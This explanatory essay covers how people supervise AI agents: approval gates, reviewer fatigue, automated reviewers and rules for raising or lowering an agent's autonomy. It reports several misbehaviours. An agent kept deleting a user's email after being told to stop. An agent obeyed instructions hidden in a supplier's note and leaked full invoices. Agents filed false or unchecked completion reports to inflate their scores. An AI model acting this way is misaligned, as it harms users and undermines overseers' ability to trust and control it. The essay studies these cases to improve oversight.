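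AP2 cannot yet express most of this in a standard way. In version 0.2, the standard terms for a checkout cover only the permitted merchants and items. Developers can add new kinds of terms, but each one needs an exact method for deciding whether a purchase satisfies it. That is easy for travel dates. It is harder for a user who wants concert tickets "close to the main stage", an example from AP2's documentation, because someone would first have to turn that phrase into a list of sections or a distance.

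A user's priorities are even harder to verify. An airline can confirm that a ticket includes two bags, but it cannot judge whether the family would rather give up a bag than stay further from the beach. The agent has to make that judgement, and Wagman acknowledges that a signature cannot prove the agent understood what the user wanted.

The user also has to check the mandate, because under AP2 the agent drafts it. If the agent has misunderstood which weekend she meant, the draft will contain the wrong dates. If she signs it, the airline's check won't catch the mistake, because the booking will match the terms she signed.

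However carefully she reads it, it will leave out some situations, for the reason Hart gave about contracts. A rule about when to ask returns some of those decisions to her. "Ask whenever you are unsure" is a weak rule, because an agent that has the wrong weekend may not be unsure. Wagman's rule about nonrefundable purchases is stronger, because the airline knows whether a fare is refundable and could refuse the sale until the user agrees.

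## When the agent must ask, and what watching it costs

An airline creates an approval gate when it withholds a nonrefundable ticket until the user agrees. The user can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, or audit its actions afterwards.

| Check | What it can catch | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | A wrong item, price or recipient, before any harm | The reviewer sees only what the request shows | Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email |
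| Live observation, with power to interrupt | A task that drifts off course over several steps | Many actions are faster than a person's reactions | Long tasks that can safely stop halfway |
| Audit afterwards | Patterns, such as overspending by $200 on most trips | The harm has already happened | Purchases the user can return, files with a backup |

Irreversible actions call for approval in advance, because the other two checks may come too late. When an agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the Meta researcher, it did not stop when told to, as Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

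Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified only 0.8% of about a million actions by agents built on the company's models as irreversible. Requiring approval for only those actions would interrupt about one action in 125. The share could be higher for agents that mostly shop or send messages.

### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, q the chance that the reviewer notices the mistake, and c the cost of the interruption. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p·L. If it does, the user pays c and still loses p·(1 − q)·L on average, because she misses some mistakes. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

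p·q·L > c

If a purchase has a 1% chance of being wrong and a wrong purchase loses the user $500, the expected loss is $5. Asking her to approve it takes 72 seconds, which costs $0.60 if her time is worth $30 an hour, so asking is worthwhile only if she notices more than 12% of mistakes. At 80%, asking saves $4 on average, but if habit has lowered the rate to 10%, it saves only $0.50, which is less than the interruption costs.

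The rule can also set a threshold. With the same p and c, the agent should ask an attentive user about anything that could cost her more than $75, but ask an inattentive user only when the possible loss exceeds $600. Asking the inattentive user less often does not make her safer, since her expected loss is still $5 on each $500 risk. She needs another protection, such as a lower spending cap.

L should include only what the user can't get back. If she can return a $150 pair of headphones for free, a mistake may cost her $10 in time and trouble. Asking an attentive user would save only 8 cents, so it makes more sense for her to check the headphones when they arrive.

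The rule doesn't account for two drawbacks of asking a reviewer. She sometimes refuses a good purchase, and each extra question may make her less attentive to the next one.

### How much reviewers notice

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and that their attention declined because of "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

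People may accept most of an agent's requests because they have stopped reading them or because few are wrong. A user accepts 98% of requests if 2% are wrong and she catches them all, or if 20% are wrong and she catches a tenth of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command.

Anthropic also measured q directly. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

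In the $500 example, a reviewer who catches 17% of mistakes saves 85 cents per question, and one who catches 5% saves 25 cents, so the 60-cent interruption is worth making at the start of the session but not at the end. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check.

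According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions altogether or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

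*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that employers reduce fatigue by rotating reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI so that they can still recognise a mistake. It also recommends against choosing a reviewer who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

### What the request should show

Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoices into a report. It then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't see the problem from the request.

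Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use this example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and gave each volunteer one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
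| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Between the first screen and the last, q rises from 45% to about 76%, which is worth $1.54 per request in the $500 example. The extra 17 seconds cost 14 cents at $30 an hour. Volunteers also refused more safe requests, and if each wrong refusal costs the user $5, that adds 29 cents and leaves a net gain of $1.11 per request.

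Most of the gain came from showing more information. Stating the consequence had an advantage over providing a log, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to ordinary use and may partly explain why they caught so few.

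Yan studied people outside the software industry. In a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, 113 participants supervised an agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who were asked about every action. Yan's experiment does not establish why, but writing the rules may have made people feel that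 they had already dealt with the risk.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Among participants who approved every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. People can welcome help they did not ask for, so an unrequested action is not always a mistake.

### How people supervise in practice

Anthropic's usage study, published in February 2026, draws on Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish, and on the individual actions of agents that thousands of customers built on its models.

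Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with fully automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, although someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the product, so the comparison doesn't show that experience changed anyone's habits.

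Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than preventing harm. In 32% of interruptions the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions help only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

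Watching an agent becomes harder as tasks get longer. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45, which is longer than most people would watch a screen attentively.

The study covers only one company's models, and software engineering made up nearly half of the actions by customers' agents. Programmers can often test code before using it, which travellers can't do with a hotel. Claude classified the actions and sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. Anthropic could not see checks that its customers carried out elsewhere.

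Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from that policy, but its own measurements of reviewers support this conclusion. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference, so software shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

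### Letting software answer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they have little control over. Anthropic's reviewer, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

In auto mode, a separate model checks any action that could do real damage. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it. In the study where human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, it blocked 89%. Each check costs very little, so the rule for asking would justify one before almost every risky action.

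It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which agents had gone too far while working for Anthropic's staff, missing 17% of them. It usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes Kai, an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams.

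Software could also try to predict a particular user's answer. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant made 20 decisions about sharing data, such as whether a travel-booking tool could have their passport details. They could share or refuse, either once or always. In five of the 20 cases, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need.

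Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicted these choices from a participant's earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier decisions and 77.7% with decisions from one to four requests. Accuracy reached 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions, but these covered only a quarter of the decisions.

Participants agreed to share in 69% of the decisions used for the test, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been slightly more accurate than the model was without a history. The test also left out every decision in which the participant wanted to be asked again, and those are probably the hardest to predict. For payment details, accuracy was only 59.1%. Most of those errors were cautious, since the model refused to share 87.5% of the payment details that participants had been willing to share.

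Even an agent that perfectly predicted the user's decisions would repeat the user's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed a task required some piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time.

### Whether to approve every purchase

A participant in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Wagman makes the same complaint about purchases. Tired reviewers may also add little safety for the time they spend.

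The argument for approval is that only the user can compare the purchase with what she wants. Card networks and shops can check only the terms she set, and an automated reviewer has to infer her wishes from what she wrote. If she forgot to mention that she wears glasses, none of these checks will catch headphones that press against the frames.

But approval tests her intent only if she looks at the purchase, and she can agree with a fingerprint without reading the page. She also gets a second chance if she can return the headphones, so the claim that approval is the only check on intent is most convincing for purchases she can't return.

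Much of the disagreement depends on how many requests a user must review. At 33 seconds each, someone whose agent makes five purchases a week would spend less than three minutes a week reviewing them, so ChatGPT Wallet's rule that the user must approve every purchase is a small burden for that person. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, and most of the evidence of fatigue comes from programming. That evidence is more relevant to a company whose agent orders hundreds of parts than to someone buying headphones.

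An agent that makes many requests can combine them into fewer, larger ones. A shopper could approve one basket of 40 groceries instead of approving each item separately. Programmers can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where mistakes do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person, based on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it.

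### Where to put scarce attention

In a long task, the timing of a check matters because an early mistake can spoil the later steps. If an agent planning a holiday gets the dates wrong, it will book the flights, hotel and car for the wrong days. Checking the dates before booking takes a few seconds, but finding the mistake at the end means starting again.

Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the total time spent checking, finding errors and redoing work. In their five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and each of the last two 85% of the time. Once the user confirms the first step, the model schedules checks after the second and third, then lets the agent run the last two without a check between them. In a test with 48 people, checkpoints reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end,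 and 81% of participants preferred them. The tasks had clear right and wrong answers, unlike many of the decisions in planning a holiday.

In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo also recommends correcting early steps first, especially when several later ones depend on them. If an agent gets a type of task right with probability s, his formula allocates supervised work in proportion to

s·√(s·(1 − s))

This is highest at s = 0.75. When the agent is nearly always right, a reviewer rarely finds anything to correct. When it is usually wrong, so much of the work needs redoing that review is a poor remedy, and someone else should probably do the task. The exact location of the peak depends on Azevedo's assumptions about the cost of oversight.

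Review can also hide how often an agent makes mistakes, a problem that Azevedo calls masking. Suppose an agent gets two thirds of its work right and a reviewer corrects 70% of the errors. The share of finished work that is right is

0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90

After a reviewer's corrections, the finished work is right 90% of the time, which makes the agent look more accurate than it is. If the reviewer leaves or gets tired, accuracy falls towards 67%, although the agent has not changed. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy based on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority.

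The remedy is to record what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it, as well as what was delivered. For a shopping agent, that means keeping a record of the purchases the user refused, which never appear on a card statement. Azevedo tested the theory on simulations and a reconstructed software project, not on a working business, but the arithmetic of masking does not depend on those tests. A company that uses audit results to decide whether to give an agent more authority needs the agent's success rate before corrections. Even that rate will be too high if the reviewer missed some of the mistakes.

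## Rules for raising and lowering an agent's autonomy

Azevedo proposes that companies record an agent's success rate before corrections, which shows how well the agent works. A company still has to decide what the agent may do at a given success rate. Parents make this kind of decision informally when they load $200 instead of $100 onto a teenager's debit card after a few months of good behavior. A company with dozens of agents needs written rules for when an agent gains or loses authority.

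### Ability and permission

Most rules for changing an agent's autonomy move it between defined levels, which range from suggesting actions to carrying them out unsupervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user still does. The table applies them to an agent that helps with a holiday.

| Level | The user's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
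| 1 | Operator | She plans the trip and asks the agent for help with single steps, such as comparing flights |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and books, but asks for her preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or needs her consent to something important |
| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and switch the agent off |

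An agent that chooses the hotel itself and stops only for payment is close to level 4, even though the user approves every dollar it spends.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A designer might require a very capable agent to consult its user before each step, but let a program that can only do arithmetic run all day without supervision.

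In its reviews, the oil company ExxonMobil rates what an agent can do and what the company allows it to do on separate five-level scales (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Separating Capability from Permission*). Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level they could allow. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

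Two systems in use at the company each operate one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It could work alone, but a person approves the important repairs because a bad one can corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues give no error or accident figures for either system, so the cases show that a company can apply the distinction, but not how much harm it prevents.

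### A promotion rule, step by step

Neither scale specifies what an agent must do to move up. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a rule for this. Their agent has a separate level for each skill, so it might send appointment reminders by itself while a person still checks every refund. Each skill passes through four stages:

1. **Observe.** The agent watches people work and produces nothing.
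2. **Sandbox.** It writes drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them before they take effect.
3. **Draft.** It proposes real actions, and a person endorses each one before it affects anyone outside.
4. **Autonomous.** It acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person deals with exceptions.

The agent leaves the observation stage when a person authorises it. Every later promotion also requires evidence. The system divides the agent's work into windows of equal size and calculates a correction rate for each:

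ρ = outputs that a person corrected / all outputs in the window

It then applies this rule:

promote if ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago), and ρ(now) ≤ τ, and Q ≥ p, and H = 1

Here τ is the highest acceptable correction rate. Q is the share of outputs that an automatic scorer rates as good enough, and p is the share required. The system skips the requirement on Q if it has no validated scorer. H equals 1 only when someone has formally authorised the promotion.

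Suppose an agent drafts replies to refund requests, and the company reviews them in windows of 50. It sets the correction-rate threshold τ at 5% and the scorer's acceptance threshold p at 90%. Staff correct 10 drafts in the first window (20%) and two in the fourth (4%), so the correction rate has fallen and is now below τ. If the scorer also accepts 46 of the latest 50 drafts (92%), the agent has met the criteria for more autonomy, but it stays at its current level until a manager signs off.

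The system moves the skill to a lower level of autonomy, without human sign-off, when the correction rate rises above a set limit or the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar. To return to the higher level, the agent must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

An agent that needed no corrections three windows ago can't improve on zero, so the rule as written would never promote it. The company could easily fix this by dropping the improvement condition for agents whose correction rate is already low.

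Tired reviewers are a harder problem. Suppose 20% of the drafts are wrong in every window, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors at first but only 10% three windows later. The correction rate falls from 16% to 2%. The agent now meets both conditions on corrections, although only the reviewer has changed. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend planting known errors among the drafts. If the reviewer catches one planted error in ten, a correction rate of 2% suggests that the agent is wrong about 20% of the time.

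Weber and Taneja ran a small proof of concept with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and an AI model scored the answers. Average answer quality rose from 0.72 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the system learned a professional's methods. It slipped to 0.93 when the topics changed and recovered when the system switched techniques. No skill moved up or down a level during the test, so the promotion rule remains untested.

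### Other schemes and the evidence for them

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a similar ladder, called a trust gradient. In "shadow" mode the agent drafts actions without carrying them out, and in "assist" mode a person approves each one. In "autonomous-sampled" mode the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample afterwards. With "full" trust it acts freely, subject to later audit. The sampled stage is useful because the company keeps collecting evidence about the agent after it stops approving every action.

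Only a person can raise an agent's autonomy level, though an ordinary program with fixed rules may lower it after a serious decline. The agent can't change its own recorded level. Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how day-to-day results should otherwise change the level. Weber and Taneja try to answer that question with a formula.

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it without supervision. Each level has an evidence gate, a set of measured requirements the agent must meet first. For example, an agent would need independent checks to back at least 95% of its reports of completed tasks before it could run several sessions that build on each other.

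Khan and K S measured how far current practice is from that gate, though they did not test the levels. In 45 real coding sessions by one developer, about 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit. Of 322 tasks that the agent marked complete after editing, only 42% had a check between the edit and the claim. The share that passed a check may be even lower, because the prototype recorded that a check had run but not whether the code passed it. One developer's sessions can't establish a general rate, but they show why an agent's own list of completed tasks is poor evidence for promotion.

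*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) defines five levels of autonomy: reading, drafting, sending, executing and committing. An agent needs a reputation score of at least 0.7 out of 1 to send email and 0.8 to run code. Committing, the highest level, covers spending money, signing and deleting, and the user must approve every such action regardless of the agent's score.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, combine three readings, each between 0 and 1, into a single score:

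score = 0.5·trust + 0.3·stability − 0.2·risk

With trust and stability at 0.8 and risk at 0.2, the score is 0.60, which corresponds to level 3 on the 0-to-5 scale that Shihab and colleagues use. They chose the weights rather than fitting them to data.

| Scheme | What raises the level | What lowers it | Status | What its authors measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Apprentice | Fewer corrections, plus a person's authorisation | A high correction rate or unfamiliar inputs | Small proof of concept | Quality of answers |
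| Trust gradient | A person's decision | A person, or a fixed program after a serious decline | Proposed | Nothing |
| Soei | Measurements that meet the gate | A measurement that crosses its limit | Levels proposed; recording tool tested on real sessions | How often checks followed edits |
| Authority ladder | Good reviews over several cycles | A verified incident or a lasting fall in reputation | Simulated | Returns and false claims in the simulation; separately, whether extra computing helped real models |
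| Authorisation score | Three high scores in a row | One sharp fall | Simulated, with no real agent | Speed of demotion and recovery |

None of these tests compares the harm done by agents promoted under a formal rule with the harm done by agents promoted on intuition. Relying on intuition is common. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes developers at the software company Zup who start by approving a coding agent's every edit and command, then switch to autonomous mode as their confidence grows.

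### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has made n purchases without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, and the purchases are independent and similar, the chance of such a record is (1 − f)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of f at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean purchases, the bound is about 1%. One failure in 300 raises it to about 1.6%, although the observed failure rate is only about 0.33%.

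| Purchases | Bound with no failures | Bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the first row to criticise a common rule that frees an agent from review after ten clean approvals. Ten successes cannot rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time. They would require 29 clean runs for low-risk work such as editing documents and 149 for changes to important business code. They acknowledge that their own software still uses ten by default.

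The bound is the highest failure rate the agent could have without making its record surprising. The chance that the next purchase will fail is usually much lower. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, that chance would be 1 in 12 after ten purchases without a failure and 1 in 302 after 300.

Repeated purchases are often less independent than the formula assumes. If an agent misreads one shop's delivery terms, it may get every order from that shop wrong, so 300 orders from three shops are weaker evidence than 300 orders from a hundred. The count also misses any failure that nobody notices. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for agents depend on assumptions their audits do not test, including that future tasks will resemble past ones.

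Resetting the count also weakens the evidence, because an agent can keep trying until it gets a long enough run. In Taneja and Weber's system, a rejected action returns the count to zero, and the agent graduates after an unbroken run of approvals. With a tolerable failure rate of 5%, the run is 59 actions long. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time takes 392 actions on average to complete that run, and one that fails 2.5% of the time takes about 138.

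A worse agent, one that fails 10% of the time, will also eventually produce 59 clean actions in a row, after about 5,000 attempts on average. The 95% confidence applies to 59 actions chosen in advance, not to the first clean run in a long history. A sounder test fixes the number of tasks beforehand and counts every failure among them.

### What the new limit puts at risk

A failure rate of 1% may be fine for groceries but unacceptable for wire transfers. If a failure wastes the full amount, the highest expected loss per purchase consistent with the agent's record is the upper bound on its failure rate multiplied by the new spending limit.

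| Record | Expected loss with a $100 limit | Expected loss with a $1,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clean purchases | Up to $26 | Up to $259 |
| 30 clean purchases | Up to $9.50 | Up to $95 |
| 300 clean purchases | Up to $1 | Up to $10 |
| 300 purchases, one failure | Up to $1.60 | Up to $16 |

A user who raises the limit to $1,000 after 300 clean purchases therefore accepts an expected loss of up to $10 on each purchase. If the agent makes 20 purchases a month at that limit, the expected monthly loss is up to $200, with up to an 18% chance of at least one failure. Her actual loss will probably be smaller, because she can return some goods and many purchases will cost less than the limit.

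The calculation also suggests that the limit should grow in proportion to the number of clean purchases. To keep the possible loss per purchase at about $10, a user who sets a $100 limit after 30 clean purchases should wait for 60 before raising it to $200, and for about 300 before raising it to $1,000.

Few consumers will collect that much evidence. At five purchases a week, 30 purchases take six weeks and 300 take more than a year. A company's purchasing agent might make 300 in a day, so formal promotion rules are more practical for companies. A consumer who raises a limit after a month is relying mostly on judgement, as a parent does. She can still use the table to see how little evidence a month of good purchases provides.

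### One record or several

An agent's 300 successful calendar entries suggest little about how well it would handle refunds, which is a reason to keep a separate record for each skill, even though a single record would grow faster. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent that has earned trust in coding starts from a neutral score when it first handles a medical task. For important decisions, that design also replaces the agent's success rate with a cautious estimate, the lower end of a 95% range. Ten successes out of ten then count as 72%, and 300 out of 300 as 98.7%.

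Keeping a separate record for each skill leaves less evidence in each record. If an agent has ten skills and each needs 300 clean tasks, it must complete 3,000 before it has full authority. More tests also give the agent more chances to pass by luck. Taneja and Weber keep a record for every combination of resource and type of action. If a company tested 100 combinations and the agent's failure rate was exactly at the limit in each, about five would pass by chance.

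A compromise is to keep one record for tasks that are similar in difficulty and in the harm a mistake would do. An agent could have one record for ordering paper and printer ink, and separate records for refunds and contracts. Taneja and Weber mention pooling records across resources as a way to reduce the number of approvals, but they prefer to keep them separate so that trust with one resource doesn't carry over to another.

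Some actions should perhaps always require supervision. Taneja and Weber's software sorts actions into 33 classes and never lets an agent perform 13 of them unsupervised, including deleting repositories and changing who has access to a system, because a clean record doesn't make an irreversible action reversible. This restriction is a policy choice, since the formula alone would allow any action after enough successes. A company that can tolerate an occasional loss might reasonably choose different limits.

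Success at a lower level may not show that an agent is ready for a higher one, because drafting an action and carrying it out are different tasks. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer systems, recommends promoting an agent based on the authority it has already exercised rather than its model's capability. The agent would first investigate live problems without changing anything, then carry out supervised actions, and act alone within set limits only after repeated success at both.

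### Slow promotion and fast demotion

All the schemes make authority easier to lose than to gain, at least in their written rules. Keeping a good agent at a low level wastes people's time on unnecessary approvals, but leaving a bad agent at a high level may lose the company money or data before anyone notices.

But demotion can be too fast. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tasks, so it would rarely keep its level for long if every failure triggered a demotion, even if 1% met the standard. Weber and Taneja avoid this by reacting to the correction rate over a window. A company could combine the two approaches by demoting an agent at once for a serious failure, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, but waiting for a pattern of small ones.

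Shihab and colleagues simulated a rule that reacts to sudden change. An agent rises one level after its score has stayed at least 0.05 above the top of its current band for three readings in a row. It drops immediately if its score falls by more than 0.10 from one reading to the next. Suppose the agent with a score of 0.60 suddenly has trust of 0.5, stability of 0.6 and risk of 0.7. Its score falls to 0.29, and it goes straight from level 3 to level 1. To return to level 2, it needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.40.

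A test compared this fast rule with a symmetric rule that waits for three readings before either raising or lowering authority, using 100 artificial histories in which an agent's condition worsened for 20 intervals. After a sudden decline, the fast rule left the agent with more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 for the symmetric rule.

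When the same decline was gradual, the result reversed, and the fast rule left the agent with too much authority for 16 to 19 intervals, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. Under the fast rule, an agent whose score slips from 0.60 to 0.29 in steps of 0.05 never loses a level, because no single step exceeds 0.10. Shihab and colleagues suggest also demoting an agent whose score has fallen below its band, however slowly, but they haven't tested this.

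The histories were artificial and the levels carried no real permissions, so the figures don't predict how often a working agent would have too much authority. But any system that looks only for sudden drops can miss a gradual decline. An agent whose purchases become slightly worse each month might keep its spending limit for a year.

An agent can also lose autonomy for only some of its tasks. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a customer-support system that groups requests by type. If performance in one group falls below a limit, the system stops acting alone on those requests and goes back to assisting human staff, whose decisions become new training data. Its handling of the other groups does not change.

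A demotion must also apply to actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is in a queue when market conditions change and the system cuts the agent's limit. Without a further check, the order would go through even if the demotion were instant. Shajari's design stamps each approval with a version number that changes whenever the agent's authority does, and a final checkpoint rejects any order with an old number before it reaches the market. Shajari tested this in a simulated trading system.

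### When someone games the score

Once a score determines how much an agent may do, people have a reason to manipulate it. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording AI agents' reputations on public blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that one top-rated feedback record was enough to lift the median agent past a trust threshold of 90. Submitting the record cost about 0.3 to 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. A competitor could just as cheaply submit one bad record to push an agent below the threshold.

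A company that scores its own agents can keep outsiders from voting, but an agent may still influence its own score. If the score counts tasks that the agent reports as complete, false reports will raise it. Su would count only verified results and audit tasks at random, so that the agent can't predict which claims someone will check. Adding independent checks helps further. If three checks each catch half of all false claims, only 12.5% (0.5³) escape all three.

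In Su's simulation, the full set of measures reduced the share of false claims from 33% to 11.5%. Checks may work less well in practice because they often share blind spots, as Claudius and its AI manager did in Anthropic's shop.

People can undermine a score without touching the data. Su warns of "authority creep", in which a company under pressure to launch products gradually lowers the thresholds for promotion. A log of every promotion and the evidence for it would reveal this if someone outside the product team read it.

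### How long a good record should last

An agent that performed well last spring may have changed since, and so may the shops it uses. The shared-memory design that keeps coding and medical trust apart also lets old evidence fade. Its trust score moves halfway back to a neutral 0.5 every 30 days:

trust now = 0.5 + (last trust − 0.5) × 0.5^(days/30)

An agent with a score of 0.9 that does no work falls to 0.7 after 30 days and 0.6 after 60. Under the same formula, an idle agent with a score of 0.1 rises to 0.3 after 30 days and 0.4 after 60. A company that uses this kind of decay should therefore let idle time lower an agent's score but never raise it.

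Su's reputation score fades with each review instead of with time. The new score is a weighted average of the old score and the latest review:

new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × latest review

If η is 0.2, an agent with a score of 0.9 that gets zero in its next review drops only to 0.72, which is still enough to send email under Su's thresholds, so the scheme needs its separate rule that demotes an agent after a verified incident. The average also doesn't change while an agent is idle, so an agent that returns after a year has the same score as when it stopped.

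Some changes call for a new assessment even when the agent's record is recent. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating an agent's highest permitted level of autonomy. A developer who gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new setting would have to renew the certificate. Shajari adds that evidence can stop applying even when the agent hasn't changed. Tests of a trading agent in a calm market remain accurate records of what it did, but they no longer justify the same limit when prices start to swing.

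## Whether a good record under small stakes predicts conduct under large ones

An agent that has made 300 clean purchases under a $50 limit has had no opportunity to lose $5,000. A user who raises the limit because of that record assumes the agent will treat large sums as it treated small ones. Economists have examined this assumption by studying people who build up trust and then exploit it, and road safety researchers have tested a similar assumption on teenage drivers.

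### When honesty pays

Imagine a human buyer who makes purchases for a client and cares only about money. The job is worth $20 to the buyer in each period. In any period the buyer could instead cheat the client, gain an amount G at once and lose the job for good. Let d be the value today of a dollar due next period, allowing for impatience and for the chance that the job ends anyway. If the job is worth V in each future period, all those periods together are worth

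V·d + V·d² + V·d³ + … = V·d/(1 − d)

The buyer therefore stays honest only if

G ≤ V·d/(1 − d)

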